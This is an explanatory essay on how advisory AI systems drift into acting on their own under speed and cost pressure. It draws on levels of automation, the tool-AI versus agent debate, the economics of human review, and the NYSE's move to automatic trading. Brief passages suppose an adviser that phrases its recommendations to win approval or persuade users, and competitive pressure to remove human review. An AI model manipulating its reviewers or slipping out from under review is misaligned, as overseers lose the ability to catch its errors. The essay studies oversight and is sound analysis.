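# How advisory AI systems become autonomous under speed and cost pressure

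## What is an advisory AI, and why restrict an AI to advice?

An advisory AI recommends an action and leaves a person to take it. Suppose a program at an investment firm follows share prices and suggests that a trader buy 500 shares of a company at no more than $40 each. The order goes to the exchange only if the trader presses a key to approve it, so nothing happens if the trader disagrees or is away. A programmer can then change one instruction so that the program sends the order itself. The program still calculates the same trade from the same prices, but nobody has to agree before the firm's money moves.

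Many automated systems have gone through that change. In securities trading, online advertising, content moderation and payment fraud screening, software that began by informing or advising people came to act on its own, largely because people could not check its output quickly or cheaply enough. The details differ considerably between industries, and in some fields people kept making the decisions. This history also matters for AI safety because several writers have proposed that the most powerful future systems should only give advice, at least at first.

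### Advice, execution and review

In an advisory deployment, an AI system makes a recommendation, and a person must act before it takes effect. In automated execution, the system's output takes effect without a person acting on that case. Both terms describe how the software is used, so the same trading model can be advisory at one firm and automated at another. The review step is where a person can approve, change or refuse a recommendation before it takes effect.

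Review is nominal when the reviewer approves almost everything after little examination. A trader who approves four hundred recommendations in a morning is still formally making four hundred decisions. A high approval rate does not prove that review has become nominal, since good recommendations deserve approval. The test is whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad recommendation, which is hard to find out without deliberately including some.

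Under exception review, the system acts on most cases, and people see only those it flags or somebody appeals. However carefully reviewers examine those cases, they never see a mistake that triggers neither a flag nor an appeal. Drift here means the gradual change of a deployment from advice to automated execution, often without any one explicit decision.

### The stages in between

Engineers described the intermediate stages long before current AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form later writers mostly use. The table below paraphrases that form and adds a column for what happens if the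 person does nothing.

| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Gives no help, lists the options, or narrows them to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
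| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, only when its own rules call for it, or not at all | The action has already happened |

Drift mostly concerns the middle of the table. When the trading program only suggests, the trader types out the order. When it acts on approval, the trader presses one key to send the order. When it acts unless vetoed, the program sends the order after, say, ten seconds unless the trader cancels it. When it acts and reports, the trader reads a list of completed orders in the evening. A firm can move from the first of these arrangements to the last in steps that each look minor.

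An AI deployment is advisory if a person must approve each action, and automated if actions go ahead unless a person vetoes them. The two screens can look nearly identical, each with a proposed trade and a button, but if the user does nothing, the trade is held in the first case and executed in the second. An overworked trader who must approve every order will delay the firm's trading, and managers will notice, whereas under a veto rule the orders go through on time but unread.

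Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a human used to perform. By that definition, the trading program had automated most of the trader's work before it sent any orders. An advisory system can therefore be highly automated, and its user may find it hard to refuse a recommendation, because someone who no longer gathers or analyses the information has less basis for questioning it.

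Critics of the scale object that a single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation always reduces human control, which need not be true. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. The levels are useful for describing how automated a deployment is, but they do not imply that every deployment must become more automated.

### The safety case for advice only

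Transformative AI is AI that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most research. Its mistakes could be very large and hard to reverse. Its developers would want it to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people responsible for it intend, but existing methods for aligning AI are imperfect.

Restricting the first such systems to advice is meant to reduce how well aligned they need to be. An AI that acts on a flawed goal does harm directly, whereas an adviser with the same flaw produces a bad recommendation, which a person can refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in a thousand is harmful and that reviewers catch nine out of ten of those. One recommendation in ten thousand then leads to harm, so an adviser could make harmful choices ten times as often as an autonomous system and still cause no more harm.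 This holds only if reviewers can recognise bad advice and nothing in the system favours the kind they miss. It would no longer hold if the system chose its wording to win approval.

In a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an AI need not work that way. The institute was a charity that wanted to make advanced AI "Friendly", which meant giving it goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this reliably enough, and put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the makers of such an AI released it to reshape the world, even after a hundred of the world's ablest and most experienced people had checked the design. Karnofsky's reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

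Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the result. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky held that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from what the software does with the result. He suspected, without much confidence, that the same would be true of intelligence in general.

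On this view, the tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nothing in its instructions rewards misleading the user. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a set of reading-group notes, compares two programs that aim for paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. The first searches for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if a person carried it out. It may well return a plan so unattractive that no one would adopt it, and the user can see that the plan is unattractive. The second searches for the sentence that would lead to the most paperclips once the user heard it, which amounts to searching for ways to persuade the user, so only the first program fits the safety case comfortably.

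A question-answering AI is better known as an "oracle", a term that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they warn that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different from the oracles in the literature, because those were agents with their own goals, which people hoped to contain, and a tool would have no goals.

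Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) allowed that an oracle might be either a goalless tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers, according to Grace's summary of the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). Bostrom compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives by itself. A genie might also describe what it is about to do before doing it. If it then waits for consent, it is at roughly the approval level of the older engineering scale. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that how they rank in safety was less obvious than it seems.

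Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had objected to the idea of a question-answerer without goals. He argued that a system able to answer very hard questions must direct its own search for knowledge, and that it needs goals to do this. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it failed to explain why ordinary software works without goals. The dispute affects what reviewers need to look for. They are looking for ordinary mistakes if Karnofsky was right, but if Yudkowsky was right, the answers may serve some aim other than the user's, which makes restricting the AI to advice both more necessary and less reliable.

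Even an honest AI's errors can be hard to catch. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace considers an AI that tries to do what its user wants and describes its plan in advance, but has misunderstood something about the user's values. Any description of a large, complicated future has to leave most of it out. If nothing in the AI's model of the user points to the misunderstanding, its summary is unlikely to highlight the detail that would have made the user refuse. Previews help most when the AI can tell that the user might object to a feature of the plan but isn't sure. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* saw a related problem with the Google Maps comparison. Driving directions are easy to judge, but most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them.

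Restricting an AI to advice also does little to prevent misuse. The year before the post, Karnofsky exchanged emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They disagreed about a great deal, but both accepted that a powerful tool would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user because it would help them get whatever they wanted.

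### How long would advice stay advice?

The same emails contain an early version of the problem of drift. Karnofsky sketched the tool as a few lines of code that would turn the user's request into a scoring rule, predict the outcome of each possible action from fixed data, score the outcomes and, in the last line, report the best action. Tallinn replied that such a system was inherently unstable, because anyone could wrap a trivial "master" program around it that asked for the best action and then carried it out. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably, though not definitely, true. The tool is possible because calculation is easy to separate from execution, but this also makes it easy to convert into a system that acts. Companies now run driverless taxis, but Karnofsky doubted at the time that people would want to make such a conversion, writing that Google Maps does not drive the car unless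 someone hooks the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Tallinn expected competition to push in the same direction. If several groups had such systems, each would be under heavy pressure to reduce its system's idle time, including time spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because the first group to switch on a system that powerful would probably gain a decisive lead, and there would be no long race in which to cut back on human review. How much Tallinn's point matters therefore depends on whether several comparable systems exist at once.

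Less dramatic motives may be enough to turn a tool into an agent. A system administrator, also commenting on the 2012 post, described going from question-answerer to tool to agent as the natural course of everyday automation. In that account, people write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky's own proposal allowed for this by letting developers skip particular reviews of a tool's requests for more data after experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Removing a review on that evidence is quite different from removing it because the reviewer is slow, although the resulting deployment may look the same from outside.

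Grace's notes describe slowness and cost as the more general threat. Checking in with an AI once a day might add little delay or expense, but understanding and approving each of its internal decisions could make it prohibitively slow. Even if that burden is small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, closely supervised systems may lose out to ones that run without supervision. The essayist Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools at learning as well as at acting.

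None of the proposals requires an AI to remain advisory forever. Karnofsky hoped that a tool would help researchers work out how to build a safe agent and test its goals before anyone let it act, after which the restriction would no longer be needed. One reader of Grace's notes on tool AI guessed that the period of relying on tools might be as short as about ten years, but gave no basis for the figure. If the restriction lapses before the research is finished, people are left with an acting system that they judged safe enough only to advise. Much of the available evidence on how long advisory status lasts comes from weaker systems in ordinary businesses, where people have already had to choose between reviewing the software's recommendations and letting it act.

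## When does human review become a bottleneck?

Human review becomes a bottleneck when it limits how many decisions an organisation can make, or how fast. The trading firm would notice this if prices moved before anyone could press the approval key, or if recommendations piled up on the trader's screen. It might also be able to hire enough traders to check everything, but find that the checks cost more than the mistakes they prevented. Arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows when each of these happens, and why the pressure tends to grow as the software improves.

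### Deadlines and queues

Some decisions have deadlines that no person can meet. Suppose a price on an exchange lasts for 100 milliseconds. A trader cannot read a recommendation in that time, and adding more traders would not help. The firm has to let the software place the order or give up such trades. People can still approve slower decisions, such as how much the software may spend in a day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, recommends putting an action in an approval queue only if the time allowed is longer than a competent reviewer needs, and otherwise letting the system act within limits that people have set beforehand.

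With longer deadlines, the problem is reviewer capacity. If a website receives a million posts a day and a moderator needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly 1,040 eight-hour shifts, every day. A large company could employ that many people, so the obstacle is money. The number of shifts needed also grows in proportion to the number of posts.

Hiring just enough reviewers to handle the average load still leaves long delays, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, items arrive at random and the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the average number of items the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the average number that arrive. If a reviewer can handle 60 items an hour and 50 arrive, an item takes 6 minutes on average. With 59 arrivals it takes an hour, although the reviewer still spends only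 about a minute on it. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. At 50 arrivals, the reviewer is idle for about ten minutes in every hour, which keeps the wait short, though a manager may see it as room for more work.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the wait before a check begins also depends on how much the checks vary in length. They show that AI can save reviewers time on average and still lengthen the queue. In their worked example, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15 percent of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that creates extra work later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Waits are longer with AI unless the workload would keep the manual team busy more than about 76 percent of the time.

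When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, an organisation can hire, let the work wait, or check less of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on reviewers' time, for instance 100 hours a week, with submissions queued in the order they arrive. This protects reviewers from overload, but the queue will keep growing unless the work submitted each week takes less time to review, on average, than the cap allows.

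One software company mostly chose to have people review a smaller share of its code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers, whose chief technology officer had called for a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, many defects do not lead to reversals, and the study covers a single company with an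 unusually generous AI budget.

The evidence from public code repositories for AI research is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor. Among contributors who submitted very large volumes, the review rate dropped from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, but the study selected these contributors by volume, regardless of whether they used AI.

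AI review may not clear the backlog either. In a survey of software developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI review had removed the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that reviewers were turning to AI because they had too much to review.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not be worth paying for. Let p be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error that goes through. A check then prevents an average loss of p·d·L. It costs c in reviewer's time, and if it delays the decision by a time t, at a cost of v per unit of time, it costs another v·t. Review pays when

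p·d·L > c + v·t

The table gives three illustrative cases in which delay costs nothing.

| Errors by the system (p) | Errors the reviewer catches (d) | Loss per error (L) | Loss prevented per check | Cost per check (c) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $100 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| 1% | 20% | $100 | $0.20 | $2.00 | No |
| 1% | 20% | $1 million | $2,000 | $2.00 | Yes |

Reviewing the system with a 5 percent error rate is worth only a dollar per case, so it isn't worthwhile if the delay costs more than that. Once the system errs in 1 percent of cases and reviewers catch a fifth of its errors, review is worth 20 cents per case if a mistake costs $100, which is too little to justify a check. If a mistake costs $1 million, review is worth $2,000 per case and is easily justified. A firm with good reason to stop reviewing small trades therefore still knows little about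 whether to review a trade that could bankrupt it. The $2,000 figure assumes that reviewers catch large errors as often as small ones. If the worst mistakes are also the hardest to recognise, reviewers may catch almost none of them.

A check can also do harm, because reviewers sometimes reject good recommendations. If reviewers of the 5 percent system wrongly overrule one good recommendation in fifty, losing $100 each time, the average cost of a check rises by $1.90, since 95 percent of recommendations are good. The firm now pays $3.90 to prevent a loss of $3, so it would do better without the reviewers, even though they catch most of the errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, and notes that a practical version may need to include queueing delays and errors made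 during review. It concludes that one confidence threshold will not generally suit every field in a document, because an error in one field may cost far more than an error in another.

*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, estimated that an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of a model's work, which cost $86. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time and the expert catches 60 percent of the errors, review saves more than it costs only when the average error would cost more than about $2,900. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time and the expert catches 20 percent of the errors, that threshold rises to $43,000.

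The table assumes that the catch rate falls as the system improves, and incentives are one reason to expect this. Suppose a careful check catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, the bonus must be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the bonus must be at least $10. A reviewer who approves everything would still collect nearly all the bonuses. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. More elaborate bonuses can slow this growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it.

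That proof assumes reviewers care only about pay and effort, but some people are more conscientious. In *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative doubts that professional norms are enough. It says firms may rationally hold back the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a fixed share of cases and paying reviewers to catch them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however accurate the system becomes.

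Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as learning by working through the AI's failures and forgetting when they leave cases to it. As failures become rarer, people must handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay in practice. For radiology, the model implies that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, which would eliminate most of the time it was supposed to save.

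### The slowest step

Review can also limit the speed of a process that nobody thinks of as urgent. Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors, can be used to calculate the overall speedup. If a human step takes a fraction h of the original cycle time, and software makes everything else s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours, one of which a person spends approving the next experiment. Making the other nine hours of work ten times faster cuts the cycle to 1.9 hours. Making them a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09 hours, an overall gain of about ninefold. The gain can never exceed tenfold, because the hour of approval remains. That hour has grown from 10 percent of the cycle to 92 percent, although the person works as fast as before. Removing the approval step would have saved a tenth of the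 time at the start, but it would now shorten the cycle from 65 minutes to about five.

Real work is less rigid than Amdahl's law assumes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to hardware design, points out that elapsed time depends on which tasks have to wait for others. A person can check yesterday's experiments while the software runs today's, which causes little delay unless today's experiments depend on the result of the check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that people can also use faster agents to do more routine work in the same time, instead of finishing a fixed amount sooner. That avoids Amdahl's limit but gives reviewers more output to check.

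### Other people's losses and faster rivals

A firm deciding whether to pay for review counts only the losses it expects to bear. Suppose a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, reviewers catch 20 percent of its errors, and each error does $10,000 of damage. A check prevents $20 of damage on average and costs $2. But if customers and bystanders bear 95 percent of the damage, each check saves the firm only $1, so it will drop the review and leave society $18 worse off per case. In this example, making the firm liable for more than a tenth of the damage would change its decision.

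Competition puts pressure on human review mainly by raising the cost of delay. In the earlier example, review prevents $3 of loss for $2. If the check takes six minutes at every firm, customers have nowhere faster to go, and the delay might cost the firm 20 cents per case, leaving the review worth 80 cents. If a rival then drops its review and answers immediately, the slower firm might lose enough customers to cost it $1.50 per case. The review now loses 50 cents per case, even though the firm's reviewers and software are as good as before. Some of that $1.50 reflects the real value of faster service, but some is just business moving from one firm to another. The firms might all prefer that everyone kept the review, but any firm that kept it alone would lose money. Jaan Tallinn's argument that rival groups would cut the time their AI systems spent waiting for humans relies on the same effect.

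*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how the limits of human review affect the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on human time and experience. Firms then find it profitable to deploy unverified systems, keeping the gains while others bear much of the risk. This result is theoretical, and how strongly it applies depends on how much verification continues to require human time. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that better monitoring tools, together with liability for harm, could change the outcome.

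Better information would not necessarily solve the problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that all know that replacing workers reduces the spending they all depend on, and finds that they still automate more than is best for them as a group. The harm in this model is lost demand rather than bad decisions, but the incentive is similar because each firm gets the full saving from its own automation and bears only part of the damage.

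Dropping human review may save less money than it seems to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that much of the checking moves elsewhere. Someone has to decide in advance what the system may do, keep records while it runs, and repair the damage afterwards. These costs often come later than the reviewer's wages would have, and may fall on another department's budget.

### Reviewing only some cases

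Since p and L differ from case to case, it is often best to review some cases and let the system handle the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a draft deserves a check if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer time a check takes, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. Checking one draft delays every draft behind it, so θ rises when the queue is long. In their example, when risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent, so even reviewers who behave rationally pass more risky drafts unread.

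Selective review can still work well. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the quality of the evidence. They asked for human judgement on aspects that mattered to the final score and on which the AI's ratings failed to track human judgement. Human judgements on three aspects predicted reviewers' overall scores about as well as judgements on all ten. However, the test was retrospective and used human judgements that an AI model had extracted from existing reviews.

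*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why partial automation may last. Raising an AI's accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good, so it is often cheaper to keep people for the rest of the work. In the paper's estimates for computer vision, partial automation accounted for most of the labour that individual firms would save. But when many firms can share one system, they split its development cost, and the cheapest arrangement leaves only a small part of the task to people.

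When people can review only some cases, the results depend on which ones they choose. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the US food-assistance programme and compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with also giving unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding the ordinary review. Even an AI that flagged every error it could detect would miss other types of error, which the ordinary review could still find.

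### Too slow, too expensive or less accurate?

An organisation may stop reviewing a system's recommendations because reviewers are too slow, cost too much, or have become less accurate than the system. These cases look the same from outside, since the software starts acting without approval in each, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers clears a backlog, but it doesn't help meet a 100-millisecond deadline, and it leads to worse decisions if the reviewers mostly overrule good recommendations.

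The accuracy explanation has good evidence in at least one task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had about 1,500 online participants judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but when it was confident they did worse than if they had followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. With GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, the best policy left 45.5 percent of statements to people. The economists estimated that this share would be 13.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026.

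If people decided every statement with Sol's help, they would be right an estimated 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent for Sol alone and 86.7 percent for the best division of work. Requiring human approval for every statement would therefore cause more errors than it prevented on this task. The Sol figures assume that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, and the participants were amateurs who spent about 47 seconds on each statement. Experts with more time might do better.

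*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) shows that, in theory, someone who delegates optimally does at least as well as the person or the machine alone, because they can always hand each type of case to whichever is better at it. The fact-checkers did worse than Sol's estimated score because they did not know when to defer. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) extends the accuracy explanation to company law, arguing that the need for directors to oversee machines will erode as the machines outperform them, including at monitoring. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) still considers a slight delay for human input worthwhile for many complex tasks if it significantly improves the success rate, though it too expects the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves.

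If human review was dropped because it was too slow, it should have disappeared first from the most urgent decisions and remained where the same kinds of decisions could wait. If it was dropped to save money, it should have remained where errors were expensive, and the amount of review should change with wages, volume and liability even when the system's accuracy stays the same. A long queue for review is weak evidence for either cause, since it may only mean that nobody would pay for more reviewers.

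Measuring accuracy requires comparing how the software alone, people alone and people using the software decide the same cases, with known right answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests two measures that organisations can collect during routine use: how often reviewers overrule the system compared with its known error rate, and how many planted errors they catch. A reviewer who never overrules a system that is sometimes wrong is not really reviewing. Haste or poor incentives could be the cause, so it would help to repeat the planted-error test with ample time and a reward for success. If the reviewers then catch the errors, the problem was speed or cost. If they still miss them, the system's work may have become too difficult for them to check.

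Few organisations publish evidence of this kind. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as the volume of code outgrew the supply of reviewers, which suggests that capacity and cost caused the decline. The rate of reversals stayed steady, which would also be expected if the missing reviews had been adding little. The first problem can lead to the second. Reviewers with too much to read catch fewer errors, so a manager who later measures their performance will find, correctly, that the system does about as well without them.

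## How did stock trading become automatic?

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) took thirty years to let computers complete most of its trades. Until then, computers carried orders to a specialist, a dealer who ran a continuous auction in a particular stock on the trading floor and completed each trade by hand. Brokers gathered around with their customers' orders and could join a trade at the last moment, so someone willing to buy at the advertised price of $40.01 might pay only $40.00.

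The exchange's computers delivered instructions from customers who had already decided to buy. They did not recommend trades, so they were not advisers in the strict sense. But no trade happened until the specialist acted, so the specialist's role was much like a review step. Economists have unusually good data on what happened when the exchange removed that step.

### From messenger to default

The first system, DOT, began in 1976 and took only 100-share market orders, which accept the best price available. The exchange later opened it to bigger orders and to limit orders, which set the worst price a customer will accept, and renamed it SuperDOT in 1984. Specialists and floor brokers still accounted for 70 percent of volume in 1990–91, 55 percent in 1997 and about half in 1999, according to estimates collected in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott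 and Moulton, 2007).

Automatic execution began in 2000 through a facility called Direct+. It handled limit orders of up to 1,099 shares and executed them only at the best advertised price. A customer had to wait 30 seconds before using it again for the same stock. Orders still went to the auction unless the customer marked them for automatic execution.

The floor then began to lose its advantage in information. In January 2002 the exchange started publishing its list of waiting limit orders to traders elsewhere, and the floor's share of volume began to decline noticeably at around the same time. In 2003 software took over updating the best advertised prices, which specialists had done by hand. By June 2006 the floor's share was slightly above 20 percent.

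Although most traders had left the floor, specialists there were still completing most trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006), which approved the exchange's next step, reports that automatic executions made up only about 11 percent of NYSE volume in 2005. The floor's share counts trades by who was buying and selling, so an order that a customer in Chicago sent by computer counted as electronic even if a specialist had to complete it by hand.

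The exchange changed this with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. The new system raised the size limit from 1,099 shares to one million, dropped the 30-second wait, and let a large order trade at several prices in succession. Software now completed ordinary orders by default, without special marking, and a customer who wanted an auction for a limit order had to choose a new order type.

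By the end of October 2006, the exchange had moved 109 stocks to the new system, and its chief financial officer reported that the share of trades executed automatically in those stocks had risen from 29 to 91 percent (Langton, 2006, *Hybrid market performance very positive, NYSE says*). Measured by shares traded, the automatic portion rose from 18.5 to 80 percent. By the middle of 2007, floor traders accounted for less than 10 percent of the exchange's volume.

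The earlier steps fit the idea of drift fairly well, since each made the specialist a little less necessary without replacing the auction. But the last step was an explicit decision. The exchange filed its plan in February 2004, amended it repeatedly, and waited two years for approval, while the SEC received 43 comment letters.

The plan also let people on the floor automate their trading. Specialists could write algorithms to quote and trade for them if they kept records and had independent auditors review the algorithms every year. Floor brokers could leave orders in an electronic file, but only while standing near where the stock traded. A broker who walked away had to cancel the file, except when leaving to recharge a handheld device. Although brokers had to stay nearby, the computer could trade without their approval. Some other exchanges required a human keystroke before a computer-generated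 order could be entered.

### Forty-five million keystrokes a day

Before giving up the auction requirement, the exchange had studied how much work its clerks could do. In *The Hybrid Market* (Pastina and Labovitz, 2017), two former NYSE executives recall that clerks made more than 45 million keystrokes on a typical trading day, or about two per second for each person. Over six and a half hours of trading, that implies roughly 960 people typing without a break. In busier stocks, the average reached seven or eight keystrokes a second.

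This was a literal review bottleneck. The exchange considered hiring more people and had obtained permission for a new building, but its managers decided that expansion would cost too much. They also did not expect clerks to reach 20 keystrokes a second. Pastina and Labovitz add that many customers did not need the auction. Someone buying 100 shares at the advertised price usually just wanted the shares, and the search for a better price delayed the purchase.

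Pastina was one of the Hybrid Market's main architects, so this account, written ten years later, is sympathetic. But it agrees with what Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, told the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. She said officials knew even before the 2005 regulatory changes that specialists could never handle the volume the exchange needed to compete with automated markets.

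Automation created some of that load. Brokers increasingly used algorithms that divided a large order into many small ones. The average trade in NYSE-listed stocks shrank from 724 shares in 2005 to 268 in 2009, and the number of trades per day rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million across all markets, or from about 120 a second to more than 900. Once other traders had automated their trading, a specialist faced far more decisions for the same number of shares.

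### Only automatic quotes got protection

The exchange also had a legal reason to remove the human step. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for linking the country's competing stock markets. Its Order Protection Rule (Rule 611) required each market to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than a protected quote elsewhere. The SEC specified that a quote had to be "immediately and automatically accessible" to qualify for protection.

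Suppose the NYSE offers a share at $40.00 and a rival exchange offers it at $40.01. If the NYSE's quote is automatic, the rival normally may not fill a buyer's order at $40.01, but it can send the order to the NYSE. If a specialist has to complete the NYSE trade by hand, the rival may ignore the NYSE's offer and sell at $40.01. Earlier rules had protected manual quotes as well. Under the new rule, an exchange could keep its specialists in charge of each trade, but rivals could then ignore its better prices.

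The SEC had a reasonable case for the change. A quote that takes ten seconds to reach may be gone when an order arrives, and a fast market that has to wait for it cannot respond quickly to its own customers. In a later review of the stock market, the SEC (2010) reported that nearly everyone who commented on the old protection thought it seriously outdated. In practice, the new rule allowed orders to bypass a market that could not respond within one second. Hendershott and Moulton concluded that this made traditional floor trading effectively impossible, because people are too slow to meet the requirement.

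The law's influence is hard to separate from that of trading volume. The exchange gave both as reasons for the Hybrid Market, along with customers' wish to choose between speed and the chance of a better price. It filed its plan the year before the SEC adopted the rule, which supports Kinney's account, but the SEC was already preparing its reform by then. The rule's clearest effect was to make automation very hard to reverse, because an exchange that restored the human step would have been slower and lost protection for its quotes.

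That legal penalty may soon disappear. The SEC's *Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026), published in June, would abolish the Order Protection Rule and related definitions. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the SEC now regards stock markets as automated and interconnected enough to do without the rule. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that a senior SEC official expects the change in early 2027. Exchanges could then use manual quotes without losing this protection, but they would still be competing with markets that respond in less than a thousandth of a second.

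### How much business did slowness cost?

The SEC's 2010 review compared trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change. The first two rows of the table compare January 2005 with October 2009, and the others compare daily averages for 2005 with those for the first ten months of 2009.

| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order at the market price | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
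| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |

The exchange became about fourteen times faster and lost two-thirds of its market share. It had finished moving its stocks to automatic execution by early 2007, but the SEC Historical Society puts its share at 25 percent in the middle of 2008, and it was still there more than a year later. If slowness was the main problem, becoming fast should have won some customers back. The lack of recovery weakens the explanation that the exchange automated too late, after customers had already left for faster rivals.

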